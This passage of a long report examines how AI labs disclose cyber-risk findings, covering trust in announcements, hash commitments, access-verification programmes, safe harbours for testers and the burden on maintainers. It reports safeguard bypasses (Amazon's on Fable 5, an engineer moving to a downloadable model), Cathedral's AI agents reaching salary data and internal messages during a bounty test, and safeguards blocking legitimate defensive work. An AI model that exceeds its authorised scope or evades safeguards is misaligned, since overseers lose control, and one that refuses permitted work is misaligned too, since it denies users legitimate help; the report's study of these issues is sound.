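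A lab's failure to find a weakness is stronger evidence that none exists if the lab searched harder. Suppose that a method has a 10% chance of containing a weakness that AI could find. If a lab's search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to about 2%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 9%. When a lab reports that it found nothing but doesn't describe the models, computing time and approaches it tried, readers can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

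Anthropic partly met the request on 30 November. It told CIRG that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" for the unstructured methods, which could replace the current standards if those fail.

The joint statement made the request harder to meet in full. If Anthropic and OpenAI now published a complete list of the older methods that had resisted their models, anybody could identify the weak ones from what was missing. The labs don't have this problem with post-quantum methods, which they have already said are unaffected. They could publish their failed attacks on ML-KEM, ML-DSA and the alternatives now, say how much effort each attack took, and share the results for older methods privately with reviewers. Companies are rushing to adopt the post-quantum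 standards on the labs' advice, so evidence of how well those standards withstand the labs' best models is more useful to them than details of the older methods they are replacing.

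## What makes a lab's claims about cyber risk believable?

When OpenAI and Anthropic urged companies to replace their cryptography faster, they withheld the discoveries behind the advice, so most companies had to take it on trust. That is hard because a lab that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also advertising how capable the model is. The warning may also lead to regulation that hurts the lab's rivals more than the lab itself. Such a warning can still be true, so readers need a way to judge it other than by the lab's motives.

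### The charge of regulatory capture

In arguments about AI, "regulatory capture" usually means that a leading company asks for rules that it can afford to follow and its competitors can't. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of this in November 2025, after US senator Chris Murphy responded to the company's report on the GTG-1002 spying campaign by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack, and said that Anthropic was using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

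Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that labs selling access to closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of models that anyone can download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that downloadable models are harder to keep safe because their developer can't revoke access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. The GTG-1002 case partly supports him, since Anthropic was able to ban the group's accounts. But the group had already used a closed model to break into several organisations, so the case is poor evidence that open models are the main danger.

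The critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that raised €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie. Comparing motives therefore does little to help a reader judge whose claims to believe.

It helps to judge a lab's claims about a danger separately from the remedy it proposes. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), finds the company's concerns about cyber security credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. LeCun could therefore be wrong about the attack even if he is right about who would gain from the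 rules.

Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026. Fortune answered in the headline of *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks safety rules would ruin the AI industry, but a weaker one to Sacks, because an industry can thrive with only a few large companies in it.

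### Two earlier warnings

People who suspect the labs of hype often cite GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of this language model because it feared that larger versions could be used to write fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The lack of misuse doesn't show that the warning was insincere. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI presented the delay partly as practice for more dangerous models, which was a sensible aim. But sceptics now had an example of a lab withholding a model that turned out to do little harm, and they could reasonably ask for better evidence next time.

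In March 2024, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's new Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities of the kind that advanced hacking groups use, with only "trivial prompting". His example was a flaw that Google's Project Zero had described a month after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized it. The Stack's *Anthropic's CISO drinks the AI Kool-Aid* reports that Sean Heelan, who has a doctorate in automatic exploit generation, checked the claim by giving Opus the two files it needed to find the flaw. Opus missed the flaw and reported another that didn't exist.

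Clinton replied that the model found the flaw about half the time. Heelan answered that the model had missed the flaw even in Clinton's own example, and that its suggested patch was also wrong. Three days after the original post, Clinton said it had been "written for a broad, non-expert audience". Heelan was able to refute the claim quickly because Clinton had named the flaw and shared the model's answer. Heelan could not have tested a post that said only that Opus was good at finding vulnerabilities.

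The Stack cited this episode again in November 2025 as a reason to doubt the GTG-1002 report. That was fair at the time, but Anthropic supported its later claims about finding flaws much better. In February 2026 it said it had checked every bug extensively before reporting it, to make sure Claude hadn't invented it. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes, three Anthropic researchers confirmed it before the company filed it with Mozilla. *When Your Agent Finds a Vulnerability* (Crosley, 2026) counts 22 catalogued Firefox vulnerabilities from this work. Reviewers later upheld about nine in ten of the Glasswing findings they assessed. OpenAI's newest models took over AISI's hardest range unaided.

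Anyone who still doubts that models can find real flaws or carry out long attacks is therefore relying on old evidence. Some other doubts from 2025 remain, because what a model did in late 2026 can't show that Claude did 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's work a year earlier, or make up for the indicators missing from the report on GTG-1002.

### How far should an announcement change a reader's mind?

Readers can allow for a lab's motives without dismissing everything it announces. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks. If it can, the lab will say so 90% of the time. If it can't, the lab will still say it can 60% of the time, because it has fooled itself or wants the publicity.

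Out of 200 such models, 100 would have the ability and 100 wouldn't. The lab would announce that a model has the ability 150 times and be right 90 times, so a reader who sees an announcement should raise their estimate that the model has the ability from 50% to 60%.

Suppose an independent tester then tries the model. A model with the ability passes the test 80% of the time, and a model without it passes 5% of the time, perhaps by cheating or because of a fault in the test. Of the 90 models behind the true announcements, 72 would pass, as would 3 of the 60 behind the false ones. If the model passes, the reader should therefore be 96% confident that the announcement is true. The table shows some variations.

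| What the reader knows | Confidence that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The lab has announced it | 60% |
| The lab has announced it and the model passed the test | 96% |
| The model passed the test, with no information about an announcement | 94% |
| The lab has announced it and the model failed the test | 24% |

When a test is good, the lab's announcement adds little to the result. But a test loses most of its value if weak models often pass it. If they passed 40% of the time, an announcement followed by a pass would justify only 75% confidence that the model is capable. So it matters who designed the test and whether anyone checked for cheating.

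Critics like LeCun, who call such announcements marketing, are in effect saying that a lab would make them whether or not they were true. If the critics are right, readers in the example should ignore the announcement and stay at 50%. They should go lower only if labs are more likely to announce false dangers than real ones.

### When is silence bad news?

The economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argues that buyers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. It describes a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't lie about it, and a buyer who can tell when something is missing. Under these conditions, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters.

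If every lab tests its safeguards and gets a score from 0 to 100, a lab that scores 100 will publish its result. Readers then know that any silent lab scored 99 or less, so a lab with 99 also publishes to avoid being mistaken for a lab with a lower score. The same logic applies to 98, and so on down, until only a lab with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with making essentially the same argument a year earlier.

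Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Schneier and Lie made a similar point when they called the evidence for Mythos a highlight reel.

The argument fails if readers can't tell whether the lab has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold forecasts they could safely release, and allows for the possibility that a manager has no information. Suppose that every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely and there is a 50% chance that a lab has run the test, so a silent lab may have no score to report. By the same logic, readers should expect a silent lab's safeguards to merit a score of about 41 on average, so any lab that scored below 41 does better by saying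 nothing. If the chance that the lab has run the test rises to 90%, the cut-off falls to about 24. A lab could therefore make it harder for itself to hide bad results by announcing which tests it will run before it runs them.

A lab's silence about cyber risk can be weak evidence that its model is safe, because a lab with nothing embarrassing to hide may still stay silent to avoid helping attackers. In the example about announcements, silence would cut the reader's confidence from 50% to 20%, because a lab with a dangerous model nearly always announces it. Suppose instead that, because of secrecy, the lab announces a danger only 50% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it is not. Silence then lowers the reader's confidence only to about 45%.

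That excuse applies only to information that would help attackers, so readers should still be suspicious if a lab doesn't publish a false-alarm rate. But they may not know which way to adjust their opinion. The buyers in Milgrom's model all agree on what counts as good news, whereas a customer looking for bugs would welcome a high hacking score that would worry a regulator.

In practice, people don't always draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information could choose whether to reveal it to others. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI news rarely get that feedback, because labs seldom publish later what they left out.

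The best performers may also stay silent. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them. A lab with a strong reputation might likewise feel no need to publish a good result.

### Giving evidence without giving everything away

A lab can let outsiders check a claim privately and report what they found. Before Anthropic published its lattice papers, three researchers who had reviewed the main one told NPR that the attack was completely impractical. They spoke anonymously, so readers couldn't check whether they had ties to Anthropic. NPR disclosed that it receives financial support from Anthropic. Named reviewers are more convincing. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, for example, had named its 21 members by the time it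 gave its assessment.

A software maker is usually the best source to confirm a flaw in its own product, because it knows the code and has little reason to admit to a flaw that doesn't exist. Mozilla's confirmation that a Firefox bug is real is therefore stronger evidence than the agreement of three Anthropic employees, even though they were careful. A maker is less reliable on severity, since it may want to play the flaw down.

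A lab that makes a claim about thousands of flaws at once can publish an error rate for it, as Anthropic eventually did for Mythos. The rate should preferably come from a random sample.

A lab can also promise to release details on a fixed date. The promise is most valuable if the lab makes it before it knows the results, because it then can't publish only when the results are favorable. A fixed date would have helped with the lattice papers. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the review group, told CNN that the expected release date "kept shifting" and that Anthropic was "kind of lackadaisical about it", according to *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic*. That is why the group put up its website early.

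A more ambitious method is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. The researchers kept their quantum circuit designs secret and published proofs that the circuits existed, gave correct answers on 9,024 random inputs and stayed within a stated size.

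The security firm Trail of Bits then forged such a proof. As it explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), Google's checking program accepted the forgery, which claimed a circuit with slightly fewer quantum bits than Google's best. The circuit also supposedly made no use of a resource-intensive operation that Google's circuits needed more than two million times. Google had made a mistake in the program, which it fixed in the April revision of its paper. The forgery showed that the original proofs weren't enough to establish Google's estimates, though it didn't show that the estimates were wrong. Trail of Bits could find the mistake only because the checking program was public.

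### Hash commitments

Anthropic's dashboard uses a simpler method, a hash commitment. ACM Queue's *Bitcoin's Academic Pedigree* explains that publishing the hash of a secret lets someone prove later that they already knew it, because any change to the secret would change the hash.

Scientists did something similar in the seventeenth century. Arbesman's *Timestamping Science and Magical Text* describes how Isaac Newton recorded discoveries in calculus by writing a Latin sentence and publishing only the number of times each letter appeared in it. Galileo scrambled the letters of a sentence about the strange shape of Saturn. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble it and got a different sentence, about Mars having two moons, which happened to be true. An anagram can have more than one solution, so in principle its author could pick whichever one later turned out to be right. With a modern hash function,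 nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same hash.

A commitment shows that the text hasn't changed since its author published the hash, but not that the text is true or that its author made the discovery. It proves a date only if the hash appeared somewhere the author couldn't quietly edit. It also doesn't prevent selective disclosure, because someone could publish the hashes of a hundred predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's public ledger partly guards against this, since readers can count the entries whose text Anthropic hasn't revealed.

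A hash can also fail to keep the secret. On 29 November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who had received a briefing on Anthropic's lattice research, posted a hash of the main paper's title to prove that he knew it. By 7:10 the next morning somebody had recovered the title, according to thezvi. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, credits the security researcher Michael DeBono, who used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched. (The Block attributes the hash to the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi instead, but reproduced the match itself in *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026).)

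Anyone can hash a guess at a paper's title and check whether the result matches, so DeBono didn't have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody can feasibly do. Titles in this field are short and draw on a small stock of technical terms. If a title has ten parts with ten plausible options for each, there are ten billion possible titles, and a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds.

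The usual protection is a salt, a long random string that the author adds to the text before hashing it and reveals along with the text later. Hoskinson hadn't used one. With a random 128-bit salt, even someone who already knew the title would need more than ten billion trillion years to try every possible salt on the same computer.

The slip did little harm this time, because nobody can carry out the attack and Anthropic published the papers that evening. But the title named the exact type of lattice the attack works on, so if the attack had been practical, every capable attacker could have learned where to look. Anyone who publishes a commitment to a secret vulnerability should use a salt, however long the committed text is.

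### Does openness make people trust a lab?

Good evidence doesn't always persuade people. MINT Research (2026) summarises an argument by Slotkin that drivers compare a machine's measured safety with an idealised view of their own skill, so good safety data alone doesn't win their trust. In the same way, a security chief who overrates their company's defences may dismiss a sound report that a model can get past similar ones.

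Partly disclosing a secret can also backfire. In November, Aaronson had no details of a practical attack, but when readers of his blog asked, he said he was almost certain that the labs had found something. The *Financial Times* called the post "very annoying", and one critic demanded that his university fire him. Aaronson had answered honestly, but readers couldn't tell which rumours he was confirming, and many assumed the worst.

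CNN reported that careless messages from AI companies were creating a "boy-who-cried-wolf problem" for security workers. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because other people had raised the alarm, but the effect on a tired security team may be much the same. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that people had lost two days' sleep and spent money on consultants for nothing. People who feel that way may be slower to act on the next warning, which came from the NSA two days later.

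## How does disclosure affect outside researchers and software maintainers?

Sean Heelan was able to refute Anthropic's 2024 claim about its Opus model, and Trail of Bits was able to find the mistake in Google's checking program, because each had something specific to test. Fuller publication would probably lead to more work like this, as its supporters expect, but researchers also need to be able to use the model and to know that the lab won't close their accounts or sue them. When their work reveals a flaw, a maintainer has to find time to fix it.

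### How publication draws people in

Labs' reports can influence which problems other people work on. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign as evidence that skilled attackers will use AI agents more. It also discusses what the labs revealed about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber that spring, and recommends that Congress pay for work to protect open-source software, small businesses and local utilities.

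Detailed examples let outsiders check a lab's claims, as Aisle did when it tested much cheaper models on the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had published. Labs can also supply tests, and their claims are easier to compare when rival labs use the same test. Anthropic supported the development of the ExploitGym benchmark, and OpenAI now reports results on it. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for vulnerability research, scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In May Anthropic offered its scanning tools to qualifying customers' security teams, and its partner Cisco published the specification of a similar system for anyone to use.

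Publishing good results may also help with recruitment. In an advertisement for an AI security fellowship with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic said that Claude could outperform human teams in some cybersecurity competitions. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part in the wider fellowship programme since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. But the programme covers many subjects besides security, and Anthropic hasn't said how many people applied because of the competition results.

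There is even less evidence about fundraising. No outside group appears to have said publicly that it won a grant because of a lab's disclosure. The labs' own grants have a better record than publication alone. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients of OpenAI's cyber grants in April 2026. When Calif found a way to take over PHP servers four months later, it had OpenAI's models and a programme to work in, so publication can't have contributed much.

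### Why researchers also need access

Someone who reads that a model passed a test may want to know whether it would do as well on a hospital's software, or whether a small change to the prompt would make it fail. They would have to run the model to find out, and an ordinary user account may not give them enough access.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage attack challenges, five times each under three safeguard settings. With the settings for ordinary customers, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With those for Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With those for Red Team Access, the next tier up, they blocked none, and 34 attempts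 succeeded.

Defense Access isn't meant for attacks, so many of those 46 blocks were the safeguards working as Anthropic intended. But because individuals can't get Red Team Access, the safeguards would block nearly every attempt by an independent researcher to check the figure of 34.

### What the access programmes offer

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" to limit what attackers can do. The programme relaxes these safeguards for people whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that individual applicants must describe their security work and show a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to watch for misuse. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and people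 it turns down can reapply after seven days.

Organisations that want Red Team Access have to prove more. For example, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and a redacted sample of recent work. For Specialized Access, which covers tests of power grids and similar systems, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

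Participants can use Claude for bug-bounty work, in which a company pays people who report flaws, and for coordinated disclosure. They can therefore publish flaws in other people's software in the usual way. In its description of the programme, Anthropic doesn't say whether they may publish a test of Claude itself, which someone checking Anthropic's claims would want to do. Members of Project Glasswing got clearer terms in May, when Anthropic said they could share their findings with maintainers, government agencies, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

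Anthropic also has an External Researcher Access Program. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic said it was using the programme to support new benchmarks, but it didn't say there who qualifies, what participants receive or what they may publish.

OpenAI started its trusted-access scheme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's aim of reaching "legitimate actors of all sizes". The scheme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks and specialised cyber models. According to OpenAI's overview, individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, a verified identity and a physical security key, and they may test only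 systems they own or have permission to test. The overview gives no specific rule on publishing results.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range in a test with its safeguards off. A lone researcher who reads about that result can use the same model, but only with its standard safeguards on, because Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue users reduced refusals on Astra.

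In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, a group of experienced cyber defenders who would advise its teams. Axios didn't report who would sit on it or whether it could publish its advice. The council may help OpenAI make better decisions, but outsiders can't learn much from it if its advice stays private.

### Who gets the most from them?

The table compares what different applicants can get.

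| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Company with its own attack-testing team | Red Team Access for up to 75 people | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Small security-testing firm | Red Team Access, if it can document its work | Daybreak Red, if OpenAI approves the business |
| Academic or other researcher applying alone | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Open-source maintainer applying alone | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
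| Applicant outside the United States | Eligible, but the country's legal environment counts | Depends on the region |

Large companies also tend to get new models first. IBTimes Australia reported that the early users of GPT-6 Cyber included Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. There is a reasonable case for this, since one fix by Mozilla protects everyone who uses Firefox. But companies that make software or sell security products have less reason than an academic to publish test results that embarrass the lab. Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but only for Defense Access unless they have a testing team that meets the conditions for the next tier.

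Researchers outside the United States face additional uncertainty about access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, but doesn't list the regions. It also says its support staff can't explain or overrule a failed identity check. In June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whatever their record.

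Neither company publishes acceptance rates by country or type of applicant, so it is hard to say how uneven access is in practice.

### Complaints from people who were blocked

In November 2026 an engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then its safeguards stopped the work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer objects to waiting days for an exemption, handing over an identity document and giving up control of his data, with no guarantee of approval. He adds that criminals don't need permission, because they can use models without safeguards.

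KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that the post got more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own, and that being blocked doesn't by itself count as a violation.

Anthropic says its ordinary models can find flaws in a customer's own code, so this block looks like a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. The company acknowledges that its safeguards produce false positives and says it is working to reduce them. It can't easily eliminate them, because a thief with stolen source code could make exactly the same request as the code's owner. An identity check is a sensible way to tell the two apart, but the engineer, who was doing defensive work, switched to GLM instead, and a criminal could have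 done so just as easily.

Some applicants are approved quickly. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how a safeguard interrupted a German blogger's work on 26 September and switched the conversation to a weaker model. The blogger applied to the programme the same day and got access. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved in the afternoon, and suggests that approval depends on public work tied to a known organisation. If so, a student or a maintainer who has never published a flaw will find it harder to get approved. People who were approved may also be more likely to write about it, so these two cases can't show how often applications succeed.

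OpenAI has received similar complaints. Security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of getting back in.

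### Legal protection for good-faith testing

To find out whether a model will help a criminal, a tester has to ask for the kind of help a criminal would want, and labs' terms often forbid that. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect such work. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument at length. Some researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them, so the paper proposed two "safe harbours", one against legal action and one against suspension. It also argued that access programmes were an inadequate substitute, partly because they aren't independent of the company.

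People who look for ordinary software flaws have been better protected than those who test AI models. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing of AI models.

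In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects testers only if the company whose model they test has adopted it.

Anthropic's promise is narrower than the one requested in the letter. The company says it won't take legal action over security research that, in its "sole determination", was done in good faith. But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't cover adversarial testing of its models, and the bug-bounty rules it issued in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks. Under both, people can report jailbreaks by email. Anthropic has also paid invited researchers to look for jailbreaks, in one case those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Someone who tests Claude's cyber safeguards without an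 invitation can therefore report the results by email, but has no clear promise that Anthropic won't suspend their account or sue.

The bounty rules also limit publication. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. The rules refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines and set no deadline of their own. Anthropic gives other software makers a deadline, which it is about to cut to 30 days for serious flaws. Accepting the same deadline for flaws in its own systems would be fairer.

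### The Cathedral dispute

A dispute in October 2026 showed that it matters who interprets the rules. Cathedral, a security startup, tried to break into Anthropic's systems under the bug-bounty programme. Its researchers failed for several days, but its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

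Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, staff and IT systems, along with some customers' contact details, but said Cathedral hadn't reached source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's article.

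Outsiders can't judge whether agents stayed within Anthropic's rules without a record of what the agents did. The rules forbid going further than is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists, but people can disagree about what that means. One salary record might prove that an attacker could read them all, but a company that wanted to show how far a real intruder could get would keep going. Agents make the problem worse because they can open many files before anyone reviews what they are doing.

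Cathedral's route may not have had legal protection, because Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes systems that suppliers own or operate, and Anthropic can't waive those suppliers' right to sue. Attackers would still use the same route. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers.

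Cathedral did some of what a good disclosure requires. It reported the flaws to the software makers and didn't name the makers publicly. Anthropic kept the affected services offline until the makers confirmed their fixes. Neither TechRadar nor Inc. Russia reported a lawsuit. But Cathedral has raised $160 million and can afford a public argument with Anthropic, while a student probably can't. A student may choose a different target after seeing that the company accused of poor security also decides whether the tester acted in good faith. Labs could reassure testers by letting an independent reviewer examine both sides' logs when they disagree about the rules.

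### The burden on maintainers

Maintainers had too many reports even before Mythos arrived, many of them worthless AI-generated submissions from other people. In May, Anthropic said that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to slow down so they could design patches. It had another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it hadn't yet reported.

Anthropic said that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this one covers only finished patches and most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched at the time. Even at two weeks each, a maintainer who fixed serious flaws one at a time could finish only two within Anthropic's new 30-day deadline.

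Slowing down also carries a risk, because attackers can still find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Sending the most dangerous flaws first, each with proof that it is real and a tested patch, would help more. Anthropic's bounty rules require a working proof of concept from people who report flaws to it, and allow it to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. Its own reports to maintainers don't always meet that standard, as with the wolfSSL flaw that nobody had reproduced.

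OpenAI has started to supply patches. By 5 November it had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the whole Linux effort at $1.2 million for 948 potential flaws, or roughly $1,300 each. That figure excludes the time volunteers and engineers spend reviewing the patches. Reviewing a patch is usually quicker than writing one, but a bad patch in Linux could affect a huge number of machines, so reviewers can't accept the model's fixes unchecked.

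Anthropic and OpenAI both offer help, mostly software and computing time. Anthropic has a Claude for Open Source programme, and OpenAI has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for free. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* promised $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws, and maintainers can now ask for subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion programme, but IBTimes Australia describes it as a subsidy for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

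Credits can help a maintainer write and test patches, but free scans also add to the number of reports. Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, is aimed more directly at the shortage because it supports help for maintainers in sorting through reports. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the amount of funding. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes another useful approach, OpenAI's Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits helps fix flaws as well as find them.

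### When more disclosure reduces engagement

Maintainers who receive too many reports may stop reading them carefully. A published weakness can also lead a government or a lab to restrict everyone's access. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a simple way around the cyber safeguards on Fable 5. The US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

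Anthropic said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Fortune (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the finding, agreed that the bypass was easy but argued that Fable was more useful to defenders than the technique was to attackers. If they are right, many defenders lost a useful tool for about two weeks over a fairly small finding. The next researcher who finds a bypass may hesitate to report it, which would be bad for safety. The government could have avoided some of this by first asking how much the bypass added to what people could already do.

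Researchers may also leave if a lab demands too much information from them. On 30 October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users that it would train its models on sessions from personal accounts, even for users who had switched training off. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that those sessions may contain a client's code or unpatched flaws in other companies' products. Some specialists said they would quit. Within hours OpenAI promised an opt-out, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026).

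The same email announced that individuals would lose access to Daybreak through the API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model) from 20 November. They could still use Blue through OpenAI's coding tool. But researchers commonly run benchmarks through an API, so the change probably made independent testing harder. It drew less attention than the training plan.

### How to measure engagement

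No study has yet shown that publishing more about cyber risk causes more outside research or faster patches. Any effect is hard to isolate. Around the time Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it published technical details, gave its partners free use of the model and started scanning open-source projects. Other labs' models were improving too. A rise in reports or patches after April could have come from any of these changes.

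A lab could test, with little added risk, whether publishing more detail about old flaws makes a difference to outsiders. Anthropic, for example, has hundreds of findings with patches. It could take the ones that most users have already fixed, pick half at random and publish a full account of each, including the prompts, the cost and the failed attempts. The other half would get the usual short entry. After six months, Anthropic could count how many findings in each half outsiders had reproduced, corrected or used in their own work.

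Labs could also publish the following figures regularly.

| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | Attempts by outsiders to repeat a result, including failures | A lab could pay for easy replications |
| Valid reports | The share that maintainers accept, and the hours they spend on the rest | Maintainers may reject real flaws when they are short of time |
| Time to patch | The share of all reported flaws patched within 30, 60 and 90 days | A quick patch may be a poor one |
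| Breadth of participation | Applicants, approvals and refusals by country and type of organisation | Approved people may never use their access |

Data on the hours maintainers spend on bad reports would be especially useful, because the labs' current totals mostly count their own output. If a lab doubled its reports but maintainers patched no more flaws than before, its total would rise without the software being any safer. Logging every hour would add to maintainers' work, so the labs could pay a small sample of projects to keep the records.

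## Who receives what is not published, and what does the law require?

Labs often share information privately when they decide not to publish it. They choose who receives it, and maintainers and outside researchers can act only on what reaches them. Since January 2026, California law has limited that choice by requiring the largest labs to publish some information about dangerous capabilities and to send other information to the state.

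### Five kinds of recipient

| Recipient | What it can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
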